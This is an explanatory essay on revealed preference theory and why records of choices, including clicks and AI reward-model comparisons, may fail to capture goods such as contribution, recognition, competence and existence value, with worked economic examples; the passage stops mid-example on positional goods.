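# What choice data miss about human goods, and the limits of learning values from behaviour

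## What does it mean to learn values from behaviour?

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what a person prefers from what they choose when other options are available. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study shoppers, and economists have since applied it in many other parts of their subject. Software engineers now use much the same method to infer what people value from records of their behaviour. A video site learns from clicks which videos to show next, and a company that builds an AI assistant learns how the assistant should reply from people's choices between pairs of answers.

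Learning values from behaviour suits things people can buy, but much of what they care about isn't for sale, such as being useful to others, having their efforts noticed and being good at something. Philosophers and economists call these goods too, meaning anything that makes a life better. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each partly answered the questions of how well a record of choices can measure such goods and what happens to software trained on that record if it measures them badly.

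### Samuelson's inference and its test

Economists once explained a purchase by the pleasure, or "utility", that the buyer expected from it, but nobody could measure that pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued that they should therefore use only rankings. Samuelson later went further by proposing to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. He wanted to free consumer theory "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept", as quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes.

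If a shopper buys basket A when basket B costs no more, she could have bought B but didn't, so she reveals a preference for A over B. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states this formally, with *p* for the day's prices and *x* for the quantities she bought. She reveals a preference for *x* over any basket *y* for which *p·x* ≥ *p·y*, where *p·x* is her total bill.

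Testing whether a shopper's choices are consistent requires at least two purchases. Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who has revealed a preference for A over B should not reveal a preference for B over A on another day. Suppose she buys only bread and jam. Basket A holds four loaves and one jar, and basket B holds one loaf and three jars. She buys A in the first week and B in the second. Whether the two purchases are consistent depends on the prices.

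| | Price of a loaf | Price of a jar | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £1 | £5 | £4 | A |
| Week 2, if she passes | £3 | £1 | £13 | £6 | B |
| Week 2, if she fails | £1 | £2 | £6 | £7 | B |

In the passing case, bread has become more expensive. Basket A would have cost £13 and she spent £6, so buying B doesn't show that she has stopped preferring A. In the failing case, she pays £7 for B when she could have bought A for £6. She has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no fixed ranking can explain both purchases, assuming she always prefers a little more to a little less.

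With more baskets, purchases can contradict each other in a chain, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, even if no two purchases clash directly. Houthakker extended the test to chains in 1950. In 1967 Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version of the chain test exactly when some utility function would account for all of them. A utility function here is just a rule that gives every basket a number, such that no basket she could have afforded has a higher number than the one she bought. Despite the older meaning of "utility", these numbers only rank the baskets and don't measure how much she prefers one to another. In the passing case above, A and B could be numbered 2 and 1, or 2,000 and 1.

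A household can also pass the test trivially. Isaac notes that the test cannot detect inconsistent choices where budgets do not overlap, for instance when a household's spending grows much faster than prices change. The household could not have afforded this year's basket last year, so nothing it bought then can conflict with what it buys now.

A person may violate the weak axiom for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. These choices are inconsistent under the axiom. But she cares partly about her standing with her host, so to her, taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. A record that lists only "apple" and "nothing" omits that difference.

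### Prediction, preference and welfare

People who appeal to revealed preference may mean that they can predict choices, that choices show what people prefer, or that people's lives go better when they get what they prefer. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, we may be able to predict that a man will buy vitamin pills every month, but if he buys them because he wrongly believes they stop colds, having them may not make his life better.

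A pharmacist can predict a customer's purchase next month from the last twelve months of purchases without any view about the customer's mind. Some economists want only this kind of prediction. For them, choice comes first and a "preference ordering" is only a formal way of writing choices down. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* contrasts this reading with the older utility theory.

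The claim that the man *prefers* the pills to the money is about his mind, so it depends partly on his beliefs. He wants a winter without colds, but we can infer that from his purchase only if we already know what he thinks the pills do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the choice of a higher education as a harder case. An applicant's decision depends on both what she expects a course to lead to and how much she would value the result, so many combinations of expectations and values could explain the same enrolment.

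Whether the pills do the man any good is a separate question. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why getting what one prefers is not the same as faring well. False beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, as with the pills. People also often prefer things for somebody else's sake. A woman who sits up all night with a sick neighbour prefers to do so for the neighbour's good, so her choice does not show how much the night adds to her own life, if anything. This second reason applies directly to any attempt to measure what helping others is worth to the helper.

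Hausman and McPherson still defend preferences as *evidence* of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and judge them reasonably well. This seems the most useful form of the claim, because one can ask whether a particular kind of choice meets those conditions. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) rejects the stronger claim that preferences constitute wellbeing, even when they are informed and rational. Other philosophers and economists maintain that such preferences do constitute wellbeing, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) takes their side. This disagreement is tied to a long dispute over who may overrule a person's choices.

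### From purchases to clicks and ratings

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a user sees, usually by predicted engagement. Engagement is behaviour that a platform can log, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. The system's designers begin with a log of what users saw and what they did. If a user is shown ten videos and clicks on one, the click counts roughly as a vote for that video over the other nine. The system learns to predict these choices and puts the items the user is most likely to choose at the top. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers in the field assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is also the one they find most rewarding. Anyone who assumes this will treat a successful prediction of engagement as knowledge of what the user wants.

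Developers of AI assistants take the same step when they train a reward model to predict which of two AI answers people prefer. Raters read a request and two answers to it, then pick the better one. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answer they pick, and the developers then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. Raters don't have to be fully consistent, because the usual formula assumes they sometimes pick the worse answer, though less often when the gap between the two answers is wider.

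Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace this practice to revealed preference theory. They read 94 papers on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. Their sample leans toward such work because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known ones, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles. The finding therefore describes one influential line of research better than it describes the field as a whole.

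The inference is also weaker for clicks than for purchases, and weaker still for ratings. A shopper gives up money, and an economist who knows the prices knows her choice set, the options she could have taken. A user who clicks gives up a few seconds and picks from what the software put on the screen. A rater comparing two answers does not really give up either one, and may never have wanted to ask the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such direct comparisons as stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or value.

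*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that revealed preferences give reliable information only about choices that people encounter in real life, a limit that all three records share. Its example is emergencies, which matter a great deal but seldom appear in the data. Chances to be more useful or better appreciated may be nearly as scarce among the choices offered on a shelf or a screen. For some values, there is a proof that no record of choices, however long, would contain any evidence of them.

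### Contribution, recognition and competence

Contribution means making a real difference to other people's lives or to a shared project. In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog describe a lonely gravedigger who can see that her work matters to society, though it brings her no company, thanks or sense of great skill.

People have recognition when others esteem or appreciate them for what they are or do. Gheaus and Herzog imagine a team of insurance brokers who replace an exploitative kind of policy with one that serves their customers. The brokers are good at the job, get on well together and know that they are helping. But insurers have a bad reputation and the new scheme is hard to explain, so the brokers never gain esteem for their work.

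Competence is having a skill, using it and getting better at it. A joiner whose drawers used to stick and now run smoothly has competence, whether or not a customer ever mentions it.

In practice these goods occur together, and people often learn that they have contributed something from the esteem they receive. But Sinnicks and Reeves (2025) argue in *Recognition, Craft, and the Elusiveness of 'Good Work'* that recognition cannot substitute for the quality of the activity itself. Anyone who bases an account of good work on esteem has trouble explaining what is wrong with bad work, beyond the fact that nobody admires it.

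### What philosophers and psychologists put on the list

Gheaus and Herzog name four goods of work besides pay: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition. They use "community" to mean doing things with others on relatively free and equal terms. They chose goods that very many people want, that people treat as irreplaceable parts of a good life, and that money cannot buy. Paid work matters so much for all four because it takes up most of the time people might otherwise use to find them.

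Gheaus and Herzog think the labour market may put a price on these goods in some places, but they doubt that it does elsewhere. Adam Smith held that attractive jobs pay less, other things equal. If so, the wage that someone gives up for good company or interesting work would show what it is worth to them, and revealed preference would measure the goods of work quite well. This may happen among engineers who could work for either a large corporation or a research institute. But people with a family to support and a home to pay for cannot easily leave a job, and the worst-paid jobs are often the least rewarding in other ways too. If a cleaner stays in such a job, we learn little except that nothing better was available.

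Psychologists arrived at a similar list by asking what people cannot do without. According to self-determination theory, a leading theory of motivation developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, people have three basic psychological needs. *Basic psychological need theory* (Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens, 2020) describes autonomy as the experience of acting willingly, competence as the experience of effectiveness and mastery, and relatedness as warmth, bonding and care, including feeling significant to others.

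A need in this sense is something whose satisfaction is essential to wellbeing and whose frustration does harm, for everyone, whatever their culture and however strongly they feel the need. Vansteenkiste and colleagues remark that material purchases do not necessarily make people better off, even when people badly wanted them. On this theory, choices alone would not distinguish needs from wants, because a person may want something unnecessary and have little desire for something they need. Researchers are still studying how essential each need is. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) describe research on three samples of employees in which autonomy was generally necessary for wellbeing but relatedness, at least at work, was not consistently so.

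The philosophers and the psychologists agree most closely about skill. Excellence and competence both cover using and developing ability, but Gheaus and Herzog's excellence also includes the finished achievement, such as a good piece of craftsmanship, while the psychologists' competence means the experience of being effective. Community and relatedness overlap less, because a loving family satisfies the need for relatedness without any joint project. Only the psychologists list autonomy, because Gheaus and Herzog treat it as a precondition for pursuing any idea of a good life and say that a decent job must not undermine it.

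Self-determination theory does not treat recognition as a separate need. Some of it falls under relatedness, which includes feeling significant to others. Praise for doing something well also makes people more interested in doing it, which Vansteenkiste and colleagues attribute to the need for competence. But they group working *for* approval with working to avoid guilt, as something people do when they lack autonomy. The same praise may therefore meet a need in one person and keep another working at a task they never endorsed.

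The accounts disagree about contribution. Gheaus and Herzog include it. Psychologists have considered it as a fourth need, under the names beneficence and benevolence, but Howard and colleagues report that it has not qualified so far, because doing good for others raises wellbeing but people who lack the chance may suffer no psychological harm. That possibility rests on an absence of evidence, and *Using self‐determination theory in research and evaluation in primary care* more cautiously describes the harm as something research has yet to show. If the harm really is absent, learning values from behaviour could miss this good. Vansteenkiste and colleagues expect that a frustrated need will push people to put things right, but a good that people can lose without distress would give them no such push. They might go without it for years and show little sign of the loss in their behaviour.

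## When can no amount of choice data show what a good is worth?

The proof comes from economists who wanted to put a value on wilderness. In 1958 John Krutilla and Otto Eckstein compared rival plans for damming the Snake River in Hells Canyon. They counted the electricity, flood control and navigation each plan would provide, but treated the appeal of the undammed canyon as outside economics. Krutilla came to regret this. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla argued in his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered" that the loss of a wild place is an economic cost of developing it, like any other.

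Some people who never visit a place may still lose something when it is spoiled. Krutilla wrote that the loss of a species or the spoiling of a landscape gives such people "acute distress and a sense of genuine relative impoverishment". Economists now use *existence value* to mean what a thing is worth to people apart from any use they make of it. Ann Bartuska, introducing a shorter article by Krutilla (1967), contrasts a local resident who uses public land with somebody 2,000 miles away who values just knowing that it remains in its natural state. The resident buys petrol, boots and a fishing permit to use the land, but the distant person's purchases may be the same whether or not it stays wild.

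### One good with two roles

Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2000), in *What's the Use?*, state the problem with a formula they take from the economist Michael Hanemann. A person's utility is

*T*[*u*(*x*, *q*), *q*]

where *x* is the list of things she buys and *q* is a good she has to take as given, such as the condition of a river. The inner function *u* scores her purchases, and the outer function *T* combines that score with *q* to give her utility overall. The river therefore counts twice. Its first role is to make some purchases more or less useful, since a fishing rod is worth more beside a clean river. Its second role is to make her life better or worse whatever she buys.

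Suppose she faces prices *p* and has income *y*. She picks the affordable basket with the highest *T*. Her choice of basket doesn't change the river's condition, and *T* always rises with *u*, so this is also the affordable basket with the highest *u*. She would pick the same basket under any other *T* that rises with *u*. The highest affordable value of *T*[*u*(*x*, *q*), *q*] is therefore *T*[*v*(*p*, *q*, *y*), *q*], where *v* is the highest *u* she can afford.

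The same result follows from the rate at which she would swap one purchase for another, which is the ratio of what a little more of each adds to her utility. If *T*ᵤ is the amount by which *T* rises with the score, the ratio is (*T*ᵤ × *u*₁)/(*T*ᵤ × *u*₂), and *T*ᵤ cancels to leave *u*₁/*u*₂. The second *q* therefore doesn't affect the rate, and her demand for everything in the shops depends only on *u*.

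This is a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if enough data of a given kind could single out its true value. A researcher with too few receipts can improve her estimate of *u* by collecting more, but more receipts won't improve her estimate of *T*, even if the river becomes polluted halfway through the record and she can compare purchases before and after.

*Preference-Theoretic Weak Complementarity* (Brown, 2008) makes the same point without utility functions. With enough data on a shopper's purchases, we could work out how she ranks every basket she might buy when the river is clean, and how she ranks them when it is dirty. But we couldn't tell whether she prefers a given basket with a clean river to another basket with a dirty river, because she never chose between them.

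### Two shoppers with identical receipts

Let utility be ln *x*₁ + ln *x*₂ + *a*·*q*, where *x*₁ is food, *x*₂ is everything else, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first two terms are the inner score *u*, and *T* adds *a*·*q* to it. Here *a* measures how much a unit of *q* matters to the person in its own right. One shopper has *a* = 0, the other has *a* = 0.2, and each has £400 a week to spend.

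A shopper does best when the last pound spent on food adds as much utility as the last pound spent on other things. When utility is logarithmic in both goods, this means 1/(*p*₁*x*₁) = 1/(*p*₂*x*₂), so both people spend half their money on each, whatever the prices and the value of *a*.

| | Shopper with *a* = 0 | Shopper with *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of food bought at £2 each | 100 | 100 |
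| Units of food bought at £4 each | 50 | 50 |
| Units of other things bought at £5 each | 40 | 40 |
| Extra weekly money needed to make up for losing one unit of *q* | £0 | £42 |

The last row follows from the formula. A shopper with income *y* gets utility of 2 ln *y* from her purchases, minus an amount that depends only on prices. If she loses a unit of *q*, the second shopper's utility falls by 0.2. To restore it she needs a new income *y′* such that 2 ln(*y′*/*y*) = 0.2, which gives *y′* = *e*^0.1 × *y*, or about 1.105*y*. The loss is as bad for her as it would be to need 10.5% more income just to stand still. (The pay cut that would hurt her equally is slightly smaller, 9.5% or £38 a week, because it is measured from her original standard of living.)

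A third shopper with *a* = −0.2 would be glad to lose the unit, and his receipts would match those of the other two. So the record doesn't even show whether *q* is good or bad for a person. None of the three is confused or misinformed, and their purchases would pass Samuelson's and Afriat's tests. Any mistakes real people make in choosing are a further difficulty.

### Dividing up the value

Most environmental goods play both roles at once, and Hanemann's formula lets economists separate them. Suppose the river improves from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Its total value to someone is the amount of income, *C*ᵀ, that she could now give up and still be as well off as before. Herriges and colleagues take this money away in two steps. The first amount, *C*ᴿ, offsets the improvement in the inner score:

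*v*(*p*, *q*₀, *y*) = *v*(*p*, *q*₁, *y* − *C*ᴿ)

The second amount, *C*ᴱ, offsets whatever the river adds in its other role:

*T*[*v*(*p*, *q*₀, *y*), *q*₀] = *T*[*v*(*p*, *q*₁, *y* − *C*ᴿ − *C*ᴱ), *q*₁]

The total is *C*ᵀ = *C*ᴿ + *C*ᴱ. Herriges and colleagues call *C*ᴿ the "revealable" portion and *C*ᴱ existence value. They calculate the amounts in sequence because Hanemann's original version calculated them separately, and those separate amounts add up to the total only if an extra pound is worth the same to a person at every level of income. For the two shoppers above, *C*ᴿ is zero, so the total consists entirely of existence value.

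The revealable portion has two parts. Use value comes from using the river, for example by fishing in it. Indirect use value is the value that remains in the inner score even when she makes no trips. Herriges and colleagues give the case of a man who can't join his friends on a fishing trip but later enjoys hearing how good the fishing was, so he benefits from the fish without buying a ticket, a permit or bait.

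### The assumption that closes the gap

Economists who value parks and lakes from people's behaviour have mostly relied on weak complementarity, an assumption that Karl-Göran Mäler developed in the early 1970s and named in 1974. It holds that changes in a public good don't matter to people who buy none of some related good. *Implications of a Weaker Form of Complementarity* (Neill, 2012) gives two examples. A public television station may be worth nothing to someone without a television, and the water quality of Lake Michigan may be worth nothing to someone who never swims, fishes or boats there.

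Under this assumption, demand for the related good is enough to value *q*. Suppose a woman pays £10 in travel for each fishing trip to a lake. When the lake is dirty, she makes four trips a year and would stop going if a trip cost £20. When it is clean, she makes eight trips and would stop only at £30. If her demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and small changes in her income hardly affect it, her yearly benefit from fishing is the area under her demand curve and above the price she pays. That is half of £10 × 4, or £20, for the dirty lake, and half of £20 × 8, or £80, for the clean one. By assumption, the lake's cleanliness makes no difference to her when the price is too high for her to fish, so cleaning it is worth the difference between the two benefits, £60 a year.

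Now suppose she would also pay £50 a year for a clean lake even if she could never fish again. The true value is then £110. She still makes four trips to the dirty lake and eight to the clean one, so the calculation still gives £60. The other £50 can't be inferred from her trips, and weak complementarity sets it to zero.

Brown splits the assumption into two parts, only one of which behaviour can show. We can observe whether fishing is inessential to the angler, meaning that for any basket with fishing trips there is another without them that she considers equally good. We can't confirm that she is indifferent to the lake's condition when she isn't fishing. To do that, we would have to see her choose between a clean lake and a dirty one while making no trips to either, and markets don't offer that choice.

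### How much depends on it

Herriges and colleagues tried several versions of the calculation on visits to wetlands in Iowa. They used a survey of 296 people in the north-central part of the state, 191 of whom had visited a wetland there during 1997. They calculated the cost of each visit as 21 cents per mile driven plus the visitor's time, valued at a third of their wage. They then estimated what a 20% increase in pheasants would be worth to a person each season.

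| Model | What it counts | Value per season |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible model | Use value only | $88 |
| Flexible model | Use and indirect use | $322 |
| Same model with weak complementarity imposed | Use value, which is then the whole revealable value | $778 |
| Standard model of choice between sites, which also assumes weak complementarity | Use value, which is then the whole revealable value | $36 |

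All four figures come from the same visits, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest. Some of this spread is unrelated to existence value. For instance, the second and third rows come from models that fit the visits differently, and the flexible model fits much better. Herriges and colleagues therefore conclude that weak complementarity fails in their application, at least for the form of utility function they used.

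In the flexible model, a person's utility includes a benefit from pheasants even when she makes no visits. We could remove that benefit by adding a term to the function that depends on the number of pheasants but not on the number of visits. By the cancelling argument above, the new function would predict the same visits and fit the survey equally well. Weak complementarity would now hold, and the $234 of indirect use value would disappear. The visits are evidence against the particular demand curves in the third row, but they can't show whether pheasants matter to people who stay at home, because the answer depends on which function a researcher chooses, and both fit the data equally well.

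So calling *C*ᴿ "revealable" is a slight overstatement. Behaviour can reveal it only after someone has decided where the inner score ends and the outer function begins, which behaviour doesn't determine.

### Can data ever reject the assumption?

Economists have often called weak complementarity untestable. Brown quotes several of them and argues in his working paper that they go too far. No purchases can confirm that existence value is absent, but some patterns of purchases can show that it is present.

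His argument needs at least three things to buy, so suppose a man can spend his money on fishing, books and bread. At present he never fishes. His purchases show that when the lake is clean, he is indifferent between a basket with many books and one with more bread, but when it is dirty, he prefers the one with more bread. Now assume that the lake's condition doesn't matter to him unless he fishes. Then each basket is as good for him with a dirty lake as with a clean one, so he must be indifferent between them in both cases. Since he prefers the basket with more bread when the lake is dirty, the assumption is false.

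His choices can contradict the assumption of weak complementarity if there are three or more goods, but not if there are only two, one of them fishing, because then there is nothing left to compare once he stops fishing. Neill describes another partial check, which is to calculate the value of *q* from demand curves in the several ways that weak complementarity allows. If the assumption is true, the results should agree.

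Brown seems right about the logic, but his test would detect only some of the people who care about the lake. It detects a man whose concern for the lake changes how he trades books against bread, but a man who feels worse when the lake is dirty and still buys the same books and bread would pass. The shopper with *a* = 0.2 is like the second man. If we added fishing to her purchases, she would pass Brown's test at every price while losing the equivalent of a tenth of her income.

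### An upper bound instead of a value

Neill proposes a weaker assumption that allows people to care about the lake even if they never visit. Suppose the lake gets a little dirtier and we pay the woman who fishes there just enough to make up for it. Neill assumes she then won't make more trips than before. He also requires that she makes more trips when the lake gets cleaner and when her income rises.

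We can then put a ceiling on what cleaner water is worth to her. Suppose she makes two more trips a year for each unit of improvement and one more for each extra £100 of income. The ceiling is the effect of the improvement divided by the effect of a pound of income, or 2/0.01 = £200. If the improvement were worth £300 to her, we could clean the lake, take £300 from her and leave her exactly as well off as she was. She would make two more trips because of the cleaner water and three fewer because of the lost money, so one fewer overall. If the lake then got dirty again and we gave her back the £300, she would make one more trip, which Neill's assumption rules out.

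This simple version of the ceiling requires the assumption to hold at every price of a trip. If it holds only at the price where she would give up fishing, there is still a ceiling, but calculating it requires adding up the effects of price changes from that price down to the one she pays. Neill had earlier found a lower limit too, and he admits that the two limits may be very far apart.

The assumption is reasonable for a lake and its anglers, but not for the two shoppers, whose purchases don't respond to *q*. If the second shopper loses a unit of *q* and receives £42 a week in compensation, she will have £442 and buy more of everything, including about 110 units of food at £2 instead of 100. Neill's assumption rules this out, as it should, because the formula would otherwise give an upper bound of zero for something worth £42 a week to her. The upper bound works where a good affects demand,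 and we have to decide on other grounds whether the assumption behind it is true.

### Does a loss always show up somewhere?

Larson (1992), in *Can Nonuse Value Be Measured from Observable Behavior?*, thinks economists dismissed behavioural evidence too easily. He wrote after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when most of his colleagues had concluded that only surveys could measure the loss to people who lived far away from such a disaster. Larson points out that purchases reveal nothing about the value of *q* only if *q* has no effect on the trade-off between any two things a person can buy. If someone who admires a valley from afar subscribes to a magazine about it, and would cancel if a dam flooded the valley, her spending responds to the valley's condition.

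Larson adds that people spend time as well as money. Someone who lost something of value could plausibly go on buying the same groceries, but it is harder to believe that she would also spend every hour of her week as before. He wonders whether someone who changes neither her purchases nor her use of time can "meaningfully be said to have experienced a change in welfare", and remarks that such a person wouldn't even take the time to answer a survey about it.

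Larson is right that the case of the two shoppers is extreme, and data on how people use their time would certainly help. But a change in behaviour isn't a measure of value. If we include hours in the inner score, utility becomes *T*[*u*(*x*, *t*, *q*), *q*], where *t* is how a shopper spends her time, and *T* still has no effect on her choices. We might see her cancel the magazine and spend her Sundays differently without learning whether the flooded valley cost her £5 or £5,000. A serious loss could also plausibly leave someone's week unchanged. If a new manager stops noticing how well a night nurse does her job, the nurse may have no hours or money to rearrange, because she has fixed shifts, rent to pay and two children to take to school.

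To get a figure, Larson also has to assume something about preferences. One of his suggestions starts from prices so high that a person buys nothing connected with the place. He then assumes that if *q* changes and we compensate her for it, her demand for other goods stays the same. This can give a positive value where weak complementarity, applied to the same purchases, gives zero. Larson says the value to non-users is "essentially unconstrained until some information is introduced". He would judge each assumption by how plausible it makes people's choices look, and check surveys and behaviour against each other. This approach is sensible, but it needs more than purchase data to produce a figure.

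### What spending says about having children

Economists ran into the same problem when they studied families. Governments that set poverty lines or benefit rates want to know how much more money a couple with a child needs to be as well off as a couple without one. The ratio between the two incomes is called an equivalence scale, and for a long time researchers tried to estimate it from household budgets.

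Robert Pollak and Terence Wales objected in 1979 that budgets can't answer the question, because a couple's spending shows only which goods they prefer *given* the family they have. These conditional preferences correspond to the inner score *u*, with *q* now standing for the number of children. Two couples with £600 a week may have identical receipts after a baby arrives, both spending more on nappies and less on restaurants. Yet one couple may think their new life is better than a childless one on £900 a week, while the other regrets having the baby.

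*Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power* (Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel, 2006) describes a proof by Blundell and Lewbel that spending data can show how an equivalence scale changes, for example when food becomes more expensive, but never its level. We could learn that a child has become 5% more costly to compensate for without learning whether the right compensation was £100 a week or nothing.

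Browning and colleagues argue in response that only individuals, not households, have utility. They ask instead how much income a woman would need, living alone, to be as well off *materially* as she is with her husband. She shares a car and heating with him, so she may need well over half of what the couple spend. They divide the income she would need by the couple's total spending and call the ratio an indifference scale. Her choices among goods can in principle reveal this ratio, because it compares one person's consumption in two situations.

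Browning and colleagues give the example of life insurance, where the scale can be used to calculate how large a payment would let a widow keep up her standard of living. They are clear that the payment wouldn't compensate her for grief. Their method succeeds because it leaves out what her husband's companionship was worth to her. An insurer may be right to leave that out, but it probably matters more than anything else to how well her life is going.

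One reply to Pollak and Wales is that many people choose to have children. *The welfare interpretation of consumer equivalence scales* argues that the usual scales measure what children cost and not the benefits they bring, and that the benefits must be greater for people who chose to have children. This seems right, at least for couples who knew roughly what to expect. Although their grocery bills can't show what a child is worth to them, their decision to have one can put a lower limit on it. We can't use that decision to learn anything about people who wanted a child but couldn't have one.

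### Where the result applies

The proof depends on *q* being the same whatever the person chooses. The decision to have a child shows this limit. If she can get more *q* by giving something up, then *q* is one of the things she chooses, and her choices give information about both of its roles.

If the two shoppers are each offered an extra unit of *q* for £30 a week, the one with *a* = 0 refuses and the one with *a* = 0.2 accepts, since the unit is worth £38 a week to her. This single offer distinguishes the two shoppers, which a lifetime of receipts could not do. A few more offers at different prices would give a close estimate of *a*. Clicks and comparisons between AI answers also can't show the value of anything that is the same for every option, because it has no effect on which one a person picks.

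But the offer has to be real, meaning that the payment must actually change *q*. One person's £42 donation to save a wild valley hardly changes what happens to it. Someone who would gladly pay that much to save the valley may therefore give nothing and hope that others pay, which economists call free-riding. We would then learn little from her refusal about how much she cares.

Contribution, recognition and competence differ in how often people get a real chance to give up something else for them. Competence is the easiest to trade for. A man who gives up two evenings a week to practise the cello shows that playing better is worth at least those evenings to him, unless he has some other reason to practise. The proof that no amount of choice data can show a good's worth applies to competence mainly where circumstances fix how much of it people can have, as when the only jobs in a town leave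 no room for skill.

People can also give up other things for some kinds of contribution. A woman who turns down a £90 Saturday shift to run a food bank shows that she prefers the food bank, though part of her reason may be the good of the people who eat there rather than her own. Being needed is different, because it depends on who else is around. The only pharmacist in a remote village matters a great deal to her neighbours. If a second pharmacy opened, she might work the same hours for the same salary and buy the same things, but lose much of what made the work worthwhile.

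Recognition depends even more on other people. People can't buy the sincere esteem of those they already live and work among. At most they can move to a place where others think more highly of what they do. Gheaus and Herzog's engineers can do this by choosing a research institute over a corporation, but the two jobs differ in many ways, so separating the esteem from the shorter hours would require data on many engineers and many pairs of jobs. A cleaner who can't afford to leave can't choose how much esteem her work brings, so her spending could be the same whether that esteem meant nothing to her or a great deal.

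## Why might choices understate contribution, recognition and competence?

If the cleaner could afford to change jobs, we could learn something from her choice about how much she values esteem, but we might still underestimate its value to her. No employer can promise esteem in a contract, and it usually comes with a particular set of colleagues, hours and pay. These difficulties come from the nature of esteem, so they would remain even if she chose perfectly. She may also choose badly, for example because she doesn't realise how much she would enjoy being appreciated.

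The way to get better data depends on whether people misjudge these goods or have no option to choose them. Experience or advice can correct a misjudgement, and a person's later choices will then be a better guide to what is good for her. But the cleaner has no option that would bring her esteem, and advice will not give her one. To learn what esteem is worth to her, we would have to offer her different options or look at something other than her choices.

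### Goods that come from aiming at something else

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argues that some states can come about only as by-products of actions that people take for other reasons. *States that are essentially by-products* (2016), a chapter of a book he first published in 1983, gives the example of spontaneity, which people prevent by trying to achieve it. Elster warns that people are tempted to pursue such states because they are desirable. People also tend to assume that someone in such a state planned to be in it. An economist would make this mistake by concluding that a contented volunteer signed up in order to be contented.

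Elster (1986) applies the idea to self-respect. When a newspaper asked the historian E. P. Thompson whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect, he replied that this wasn't really the point, because such rallies give people self-respect. He added that Chartism, the nineteenth-century campaign for working men's votes, had been very good for the Chartists even though they never got their Charter. Elster answers that the Chartists gained self-respect only because they fought seriously for the Charter and thought they might win it. He makes a similar point about skill, arguing that a chess player can't play for elegance instead of victory because there are no elegant ways of losing.

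Contribution seems to work similarly. Tyssedal (2023), in *Good Work*, argues that it makes sense to value one's own contribution only if one already cares about the people it helps, and calls valuing it without such care "contribution-fetishism". Someone who does care may also value the activity of helping. Parents, for instance, usually want to look after their children themselves as well as pay for what the children need.

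Suppose a retired teacher is choosing between a pottery class and tutoring refugees. She thinks about how much she would enjoy the pottery and how much the refugees would learn, and narrowly decides on pottery. She doesn't consider how much better her own life would be with people relying on her. If she had, she would have chosen tutoring, so her choice understates the value of contribution.

Elster considers the objection that people might bring about by-products indirectly. The teacher could choose tutoring partly because volunteering has been good for her before, and then think only about her pupils during the lessons. In that case her choice would reflect the benefit to her. This objection seems right for many everyday goods. Choices therefore understate by-products mainly when people haven't yet learned what an activity will do for them, or think it would be selfish to consider that.

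### Esteem that nobody can buy

Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, ask whether people can compete for esteem and trade it like other goods. One obstacle is that people who openly seek esteem tend to lose it. They quote Elster's remark that "nothing is so unimpressive as behaviour designed to impress". Another is that esteem is an involuntary response to how someone seems, so a flatterer can sell praise but can't choose to esteem the buyer.

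Brennan and Pettit argue that neither obstacle is as serious as it looks. People can seek esteem for skill more openly than esteem for virtue, because a pianist who obviously wants to impress her audience still shows that she can play, while a man who is kind in order to win approval gives much weaker evidence of being a kind person. And although people can't trade esteem itself, they can offer things that lead to it, such as paying attention to someone's work, praising it to others or being seen to work with them. A Nobel laureate who takes on a junior colleague passes on some of his standing. But these favours have to look sincere, so an open bargain usually spoils them.

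Brennan and Pettit also describe the "virtual" pursuit of esteem, which causes the most trouble for anyone studying choices. A civil servant might work hard out of habit and interest and hardly ever think about her reputation. If her colleagues stopped appreciating her, she would soon notice, and she would make less effort or leave. Esteem matters a great deal to her, but while she has it, she doesn't need to do anything to get it. If her colleagues appreciated her for ten years, a record of her choices over that time might not include a single one made for the sake of esteem. Her choices would show how much she valued it only if she lost it and, unlike the night nurse, was free to respond.

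### When everyone competes for standing

People earn esteem partly by comparison with others. Brennan and Pettit say this is true even of qualities such as honesty and kindness, which everyone could have at once. Someone who picks up the litter outside her fence will be highly regarded if most householders ignore theirs, but will get little credit if they all pick it up. The Duke Chronicle's *Brennan talks of esteem, not money* (2003) reports Brennan's remark that the economy of esteem has "a tidal character". When standards rise, people have to do more to earn the same esteem.

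The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things that stay scarce however rich a society becomes, such as the top jobs and the most secluded houses. Robert Frank and other economists have since studied how people spend money to keep up with each other. Suppose two estate agents share an office, and each could lease a smarter car for £3,000 a year that is no more useful than his old one. If only one leases a car, he gains standing that he values at £4,000, and his colleague loses standing worth as much to him.

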